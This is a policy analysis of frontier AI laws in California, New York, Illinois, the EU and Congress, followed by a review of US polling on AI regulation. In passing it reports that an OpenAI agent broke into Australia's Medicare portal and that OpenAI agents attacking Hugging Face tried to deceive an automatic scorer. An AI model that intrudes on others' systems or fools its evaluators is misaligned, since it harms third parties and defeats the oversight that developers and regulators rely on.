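California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York can fine up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same limits for Illinois. New York's original bill set those limits at $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. At its recent rate of revenue, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million,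 whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% would be about $2 billion.

### What California and New York require

Large developers in both states must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they use outside evaluators. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, including how much outsiders took part. Neither law requires them to use outside evaluators, so a developer could report that none took part and still comply.

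Either state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a promise in the framework to let outsiders test every new model would be binding. But the developer can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If the four companies that weakened their promises to pause had put those promises in such frameworks, they could still have weakened them, but they would have had to publish their reasons.

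Both laws forbid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Outside evaluators who see private documents, as METR did at Anthropic, could help enforce this. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and a court would have to decide whether a particular statement broke the law.

The laws also cover models the public never sees. Normally every three months, large developers must send officials a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. These summaries are confidential, so independent researchers can't see them. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from documents they publish, but they must describe what they removed and why. They must also keep the full text for five years, which at least preserves it for a later investigation.

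The one direct benefit for independent researchers, such as university teams, is that they can report serious incidents to the state, as any member of the public can. Officials must review developers' reports, but they can choose whether to review those from the public.

California law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting evidence of a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, and may not use a contract to stop them. Large developers must set up an anonymous internal channel and send the whistleblower monthly updates. Other employees can still use the state's general whistleblower law.

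The new law's whistleblower protections don't cover embedded evaluators, because they aren't employees of the developer. If a member of Anthropic's risk team and a visiting METR researcher see the same alarming test result, the law protects the employee when she reports it to the attorney general, but the researcher depends on the terms METR negotiated. New York's act has no whistleblower clause. Earlier drafts had one, along with a requirement for outside audits, but both were dropped in the final negotiations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

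New York could still require more disclosure. Its RAISE Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this office can write rules. The act lets the office consider further publication requirements, including information about what happened after an incident.

### Would the laws have covered the Medicare breach?

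California gives developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it. New York gives them 72 hours from deciding that one has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe one has. Both states shorten the limit to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The breach of Australia's Medicare portal shows how much depends on the definition. An OpenAI agent broke into the portal in June 2026, and OpenAI told the Australian government nearly three months later. Both states define a critical safety incident in the same four ways:

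| Definition | The Medicare breach |
| --- | --- |
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights that leads to death or injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true | No; the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | Arguably a loss of control, but no known injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | No public evidence of this |

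The breach therefore probably would not count, and OpenAI would have had no duty to report it under either law.

Suppose that it did count. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12. New York's deadline would have been August 15 at the latest and California's would have been August 27. OpenAI emailed the Australian agency on September 10, which was 26 days after the first of those dates and 14 days after the second. (New York's law was not yet in effect, so its deadline is purely hypothetical.)

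Even a report filed on time would have gone to a state office, not to Australia. Neither law requires a developer to tell the victim. Officials may share reports with certain other public bodies, but the reports are exempt from public records requests. Journalists and researchers might have learned only that the incident count in an annual summary had risen by one.

The attack on Hugging Face is more likely to meet the definition, because some of the agents tried to deceive OpenAI's automatic scorer. The laws exclude deception during a test designed to provoke it, but this test was designed to measure hacking. OpenAI could still argue that fooling a scorer is different from subverting the company's monitoring, or that the behaviour did not show a higher catastrophic risk.

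A June 2026 draft federal law would have dropped the requirement for actual harm, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That would have brought near-misses and break-ins like the Medicare one closer to meeting the definition. But the draft also left out models that deceive their developers, one of the behaviours safety researchers most want to hear about. A better definition would cover near-misses, deception of developers and any unauthorised access to another organisation's computers.

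### Filings and enforcement so far

Outsiders have learned very little from the confidential filings in California. Annual summaries of incidents are due starting January 1, 2027 in California and a year later in New York. Both states' summaries will combine the incidents and remove the names, so readers may learn how many incidents there were but not which companies were responsible.

California is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under older, general laws. It is seeking $2,500 per violation, although SB 53 allows up to $1 million. One reason the state did not use SB 53 may be that law's narrow definition of an incident. The case suggests that general laws can still work where a specialised one does not fit, and a trial could make public some of the evidence that SB 53 keeps confidential.

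### Illinois's annual audit

The Illinois law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. California and New York have no such rule, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out. The audits start on January 1, 2028, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says gives developers time to prepare. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general will oversee the law, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The law also creates confidential reporting channels and protections for employees who raise safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

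In Illinois, developers will hire their own auditors, the same arrangement that led to invented readings in Gujarat. The audit covers only whether a developer complies with its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. All the large developers will also need auditors at about the same time, and the field has only a few hundred full-time testers.

Some audits may begin sooner without a law. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By the same date, each company is to set up an internal safety monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee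 meet by then to review compliance.

These promises are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. Still, the audits could give Illinois a year of experience to draw on before its own requirement begins, especially if the companies publish what the auditors were able to see.

### The European rules

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. This threshold is a tenth of the American one and applies regardless of the developer's revenue. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

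Since August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it. The Office can appoint independent experts for the evaluation, so people the developer did not choose can inspect the model, which none of the three American laws provides for. But the Office decides whom to appoint and what to examine, so outside researchers can't use this power themselves to test a theory about a particular model.

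The code of practice goes further for developers that sign it. They must have qualified outsiders evaluate a new model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they cannot find anyone suitable. After release, they must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also publish the criteria for choosing evaluators, so researchers without contacts at the company can at least apply.

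Signatories also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators by taking legal action or closing their accounts, if the evaluators follow rules on matters such as user data and public safety. A signatory normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. These commitments come closer than any of the other measures to the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed. They have two weaknesses: the company still picks the evaluators, and signing is voluntary. Meta declined to sign when the code came out in 2025, although the Act still applies to companies that don't sign.

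The code's deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms. The deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches is five days. The Medicare breach fits that category better than anything in the American definitions, though it is unclear how the rules would apply to a victim outside the EU.

The EU's whistleblower rules protect contractors as well as employees who report violations. A contract evaluator at a developer's European office would probably be safer reporting a violation than one doing the same job in San Francisco.

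CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in America and abroad, on making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. There is much less agreement on who should check that the frameworks are any good.

### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which The Next Web described in October 2026 in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

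| Proposal | Who would evaluate models | How the government could stop a model | Effect on stronger state laws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | By blocking it | They survive |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | By refusing approval before release | They survive |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government staff inside the companies | By blocking it, or through an emergency order | They survive |
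| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who need no licence | By proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court | It would override some |

FRONTIER grew out of a June discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Under that draft, CAISI would license private "independent verification organisations" to audit developers. If an auditor found a potential hazard, the developer would have to report it or face a $1 million penalty, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

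The sponsors introduced FRONTIER in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's requirements varied with the developer's size. Hashim and colleagues call Trahan's revised version the least prescriptive of the three because it has no binding federal safety standards. They also note that Obernolte is not formally a sponsor.

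Supporters of private verifiers think they could adapt faster than written rules. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, argued for a competitive market of verifiers that the government holds responsible for real-world results. Competition could improve the verifiers' methods, but if developers chose their own verifiers, it could also reward leniency, as it did among credit rating agencies. Catastrophes are also too rare to expose a bad verifier in time.

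The technology industry group NetChoice objected to the June draft for a different reason, saying that aggressive audits and data sharing could put trade secrets and private records at risk. Licensing could reduce that risk if the government set strict security standards, though attackers have targeted even experienced evaluators such as METR.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a federal blueprint, questions whether private verifiers are necessary, since there are only about five frontier developers and the government might be able to test their models faster and more independently than a new industry could. But it warns that the strength of any requirement for federal checks depends on CAISI's capacity to carry them out. CAISI's $10 million budget is a serious obstacle to either approach, since somebody has to inspect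 the private verifiers too.

The MONITOR Act, from Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require a licence for each advanced model before release, and independent verification organisations would do the testing. Schiff (2026) had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that independent monitors inside AI companies were a promising idea and that every AI company should be required to have them.

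Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that the June 2026 order made submitting models for testing voluntary and ruled out mandatory approval. Yet that same month the administration was deciding which customers could use some new models. A statute would at least give developers and the public a written procedure to appeal to, but it would also create the kind of licensing office most exposed to regulatory capture.

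The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as the attack on Hugging Face. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models improve and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

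They consider SAFE the strongest of the bills, and it is the only one with a Republican backer. Their main criticism is that most of it would not take effect for 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the evaluators might not start until September 2028.

SAFE would stop companies from choosing their own evaluators, but the government would then control both the evidence and its release. This is a drawback because a senator has had to ask the White House to let CAISI publish its findings. A requirement to publish each evaluation, with narrow exceptions for security, would make the bill much more useful to independent researchers.

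Anthropic's draft would require much less of companies. Safety advocates criticised it as weaker than the main bill then before Congress. It has no licensing requirement, so the government would find it harder to exclude evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly to developers. A court hearing would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but evidence of an imminent catastrophe could come too late or be held by the developer. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

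None of these proposals is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 AI bills had passed committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. A new Congress begins on January 3, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

### Where federal action could override state law

The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. IAPP reports that the White House issued an order threatening states with Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the administration would have to persuade a court to rule the law invalid or persuade the state to drop it to keep its funding.

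Congress has more power over state laws, since a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have blocked state rules on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework so far for frontier AI safety but thought the override made it harmful overall. The consumer group Public Citizen called it a "disastrous proposal". The group's J.B. Branch objected in Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward* that it would replace state action with federal testing systems that did not yet exist.

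July's FRONTIER bill had a narrower override. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, which supports the bill, the act would take precedence over new state laws on outside audits, incident reporting and risk disclosures, but would mostly leave states free to regulate how people use AI. Those three subjects matter most for outside scrutiny. Overriding state laws on them would do little harm if strong federal audits replaced the state ones at the same time, but a lot if the federal system took years to start.

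By December all three leading bills left stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable political shift. The shift may not last, because sponsors could agree to override those state laws in exchange for Republican votes.

California and New York have both prepared for federal rules by letting officials accept a federal incident report in place of the state one, provided the federal standard is at least as strict. This addresses much of the complaint about duplicate paperwork without lowering the standard. California's SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal agency's contract with a developer. A developer doing secret military work under such a contract could therefore withhold some information from the state even if Congress passed nothing.

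State laws are getting more ambitious. On the first day of their new session in December 2026, California lawmakers introduced bills on independent oversight of frontier developers and on AI systems that improve themselves. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that the June federal draft could conflict with some of them if Congress revived it. California and Illinois also override local AI rules, so San Francisco could not pass its own audit requirement for managing catastrophic risks.

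### Research money, safe harbor and access

The American laws provide almost no money for independent research. The main exception is CalCompute, a public computing cluster proposed in SB 53. The law only calls for a group of 14 people, including academics, union representatives, public-interest advocates and technical experts, to plan the cluster. Their report, due by January 1, 2027, would cover costs, possible funding and who could use the machines. But this part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it, and the group dissolves once it submits the report.

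Like the National AI Research Resource, a working CalCompute could help academics who cannot afford chips, but it would not give them access to developers' unreleased models. The law does not reserve computing time for safety research, so medical or climate projects might use most of it. The law would also let the University of California accept private donations if the university ran the cluster. If AI companies donated, CalCompute would depend partly on industry money.

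New York will charge large developers fees to cover the cost of its new office, and Cooley reports that Illinois will charge similar fees. These fees resemble the compulsory levy that could fund independent research, but New York's act limits them to the cost of administering the law. A legislature could extend them to cover research grants or auditors' pay without creating a new way to collect money. This would be especially useful in Illinois, where the state could then pay the auditors and choose them at random.

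None of the three state laws has a safe harbor for good-faith testing. New York's act exempts universities in the state from developers' duties when they do academic research on AI, but it does not stop a company from suspending a professor's account. States cannot exempt anyone from the federal laws on computer misuse and copyright, but they could require large developers to authorise good-faith testing and promise not to sue over it. New York already makes large developers register before they operate in the state, so it could make that promise a condition of registration.

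Access is the largest gap. American audit rules and bills would give access to auditors, licensed verifiers or government staff, and the European code gives it to evaluators whom the company accepts. None of them gives an uninvited researcher the right to examine an unreleased model, even if she has her own funding and a good research question.

The EU has created a legal right of access to data for research on social media. Under its Digital Services Act, a national regulator can approve researchers who are independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. A very large platform must then give them the data they need to study certain risks to society. A version for AI would need stricter security, because a model without safeguards is more dangerous than a set of posts. The regulator could start with supervised access to test results and incident records, and allow researchers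 to test the model on the developer's computers. The developer could object that a project was unsafe, but the regulator would decide.

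## What surveys show about support for AI regulation

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, according to a late September 2026 survey of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% held this view, while 8% thought development was too slow and roughly a quarter thought the pace was about right. Majorities in both parties said "too fast", at 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same about promoting innovation.

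Quinnipiac University published a national poll of adults, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on September 30. In it, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. More people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm by themselves (33%).

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), written for the website Our World in Data, compares five surveys from 2026. The pollsters were Pew Research Center, Gallup with Bentley University, Quinnipiac, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg centre, and Ipsos on behalf of ABC News and the Washington Post. Their samples ranged from 1,320 to 3,488 adults. Roser included only surveys that recruit people at random, not "opt-in" panels, which anyone can join. Opt-in panels can give very inaccurate results. In one,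 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew put the same question to a random sample, 3% did.

All five surveys found more negative views than positive ones, but the size of the gap depended on the question. Pew offered a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", which 37% chose, while 52% were mostly concerned and 9% were mostly excited. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, 55% said more harm and 34% said more good.

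The incidents of 2026 seem to have changed these general views little. Quinnipiac's figure for "more harm" was 53% in September, although OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face since the March poll. In Pew Research Center's yearly figures (2026), the share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has changed little since.

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), the polling company's own yearly survey of 32 countries, found that almost equal numbers of people were excited and nervous about AI, and that the same people were often both. Excitement was more common in Asia and Latin America, and nervousness in Europe and North America, so American polls are a poor guide to world opinion.

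Google also paid for a survey of 21 countries. According to Ipsos (2026), it found that people remained excited about many uses of AI and preferred advancing it to protecting affected industries. Both surveys may be accurate, since they covered different questions and different sets of countries. But sponsors of polls, like sponsors of other research, usually have a say in the questions.

### Support for outside testing

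Several pollsters have asked about measures similar to independent evaluation. Verasight, a polling company, sponsored its own survey, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that studies AI regulation, designed and ran the poll in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

| Poll | Sample | Proposal | Support | Oppose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verasight, June 2026 | 1,690 adults | Independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment | 89% | 11% |
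| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | US adults | Independent safety standards for AI companies, even if they slow development | 86% | 9% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same | National-security testing by the federal government | 59% | 23% |

The responses in Verasight's poll add up to 100%, so respondents apparently could not say they were unsure. That may explain much of the difference between its 89% and the AI Policy Institute's 71%, because 16% of the institute's respondents neither supported nor opposed mandatory testing. The institute also used an opt-in panel, which Roser would have excluded. In 2023, the institute had YouGov repeat some of its questions and got similar results, but that was not a check on the 2026 sample.

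Even with those weaknesses, supporters outnumbered opponents by at least five to two in every row, and the polls with the highest support do not come from campaign groups. Support also differs little by party. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 72% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans backed mandatory testing.

### Whom people trust to judge safety

Americans do not trust AI companies much. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, covered in Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, 27% trusted businesses in general to use AI responsibly. When Verasight asked about the regulations that AI companies have proposed for themselves, 43% thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

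People distrust AI companies, but they don't have much confidence in politicians either. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 39% of respondents trusted neither. In a safety dispute between the government and a company, 49% of Verasight's respondents would give the government the final say, 16% would give it to the company, and 35% were unsure. When Verasight asked who was better placed to judge whether a particular model was safe, 30% chose the government, 14% chose the model's developer, Anthropic, and 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation.

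The public may prefer scientists to AI companies for decisions about AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025) commissioned a survey on who should decide how advanced AI develops. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations were the three most popular choices, and the companies building AI came fourth. The institute campaigns for regulation, so it had a reason to welcome this result. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a University of Wisconsin survey, found a partisan gap in trust in scientists on AI. A publicly funded university team would therefore probably seem more credible than a company's own staff, though not equally so to everyone.

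### How wording changes the answers

The AI Policy Institute asked about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, to last until research proved them safe. Support was 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when it was mandatory safety standards. Support for a ban on local data centres, worded identically in both cases, fell less, from 57% when the alternative was data centres without AI rules to 38% when it was data centres with them.

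The first pair of results are best read as showing that most voters want some rules and will accept a ban if it is the only option offered, though an advocate could use them to claim either that most voters want to stop AI development or that few do. Other polls fit this reading. Just under two-thirds of adults in the Future of Life Institute's survey supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. When Quinnipiac offered four options a year later, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the network's own poll from the same month, which also found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

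Polls on state AI laws have a similar problem. In January 2026, the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, surveyed about 1,800 people. Asked to choose between two positions, 57% said states should be able to pass AI laws and 24% said they should not. The question began by mentioning President Trump's order against such laws, so some people may have answered based on their opinion of him.

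The AI Policy Institute also offered respondents a compromise. Half would let states regulate AI until Congress passes a law, 20% would let them do so indefinitely, and 16% would bar them. The 57% in the January poll therefore does not establish that most people would oppose a federal law that overrides state ones. Many who side with the states may be happy for Congress to take over if it passes a law.

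People also differ in what they take "AI" to mean. In October 2025, the newsletter secondraven surveyed 500 American adults for *What Do People Really Think About AI?* Half agreed with a standard Ipsos statement that products using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been thinking about when they answered. People who had thought about their own daily experience gave almost the opposite answers to people who had thought about society. Neither group was necessarily thinking about the unreleased frontier models that matter most to safety researchers.

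### From general concern to a particular law

A voter who is worried about AI could reasonably support any of the bills before Congress, or none of them. Fox News found in December 2025 that eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach to AI but were divided over who should regulate it. Support for "independent review" is nearly as vague. Verasight's question did not specify who would choose the reviewers, who would pay them or what they could see. Audits by firms that the developer hires, as in Illinois, and audits by reviewers drawn at random, as in Gujarat, could both count as independent review, but they would probably produce very different results.

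Opinion polls can't show that difference, however strongly people support the audits, but they can show whether people consent to a policy and whom they would believe. Strong public support might make a reform harder to undo than Italy's random draw of auditors was. If people distrust companies' own safety claims, an accurate report from a trusted outsider is worth more than an equally accurate one from the company.

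Most of these questions also let people support a measure without giving anything up. The AI Policy Institute came closest to asking about public spending when it asked whether to authorise the federal AI testing office, which 67% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans supported. The published result doesn't include a budget. The Institute for Progress estimates that fully funding the office would cost $84 million a year, or about 25 cents per American. Spending 1% of GDP on reducing AI risk, far below the averages in Jones's simulations, would cost roughly $900 per American, which people willing to pay for the office might refuse.

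Some pollsters do mention a downside to regulation, though not a financial one. Quinnipiac asked about safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and Gallup used a similar phrase in a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt. According to Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals*, 80% of adults in the Gallup survey wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. But the 64% who already think AI is developing too fast may see a slowdown as a reason to support regulation rather than a downside.

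Asking about falling behind China is a better test of support for regulation. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling company Change Research in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter regulation even if the United States might lose its lead. This is good evidence that support holds up against one of the main arguments against regulation. It is weaker evidence that people would give up something they value, since slightly under half of AP-NORC's respondents thought competing with China was highly important.

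To measure support for spending, a pollster could randomly split a sample into groups and give each a different cost. One group might hear that a research programme would add $1 a year to their taxes, another $50 and another $900. If support fell from 80% to 60% to 15% as the cost rose, lawmakers would have a rough idea of how large a budget voters would accept. The figures would probably still overstate support, because respondents don't have to pay.

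### What AI researchers and other experts say

Experts' answers depend on the question too. University College London researchers asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries, working in companies, universities and governments, what worried them most about AI. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes how the team sorted thousands of written answers by hand, and acknowledges that this involved subjective judgement. The worries were varied and mostly about immediate effects on society, and human extinction was far from the main theme.

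This is compatible with the survey that Jones cites, in which the median AI researcher put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance could still worry more about fraud or lost jobs if she considers them almost certain. Asking for a probability also makes every respondent think about extinction, whereas an open question collects whatever comes to mind first. The London survey is therefore better evidence of what researchers would like someone to work on, and weak evidence that they consider the risk of extinction negligible.

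Security specialists sound more alarmed. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of the national security experts surveyed thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe met or exceeded what they would tolerate in pursuit of global AI leadership. Respondents included former senior officials and retired military commanders, whose work may have taught them to assess the risk of disasters but not necessarily how AI models behave. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey.

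The most useful survey for drafting an access law would be one of the few hundred people who test frontier models for a living. They could report how often a company had refused them access, cut short their testing time or asked them to remove a finding. Their answers would be more reliable than anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction, because they would be describing their own work. The survey would need to be anonymous, since many of them depend on the same companies for future access.
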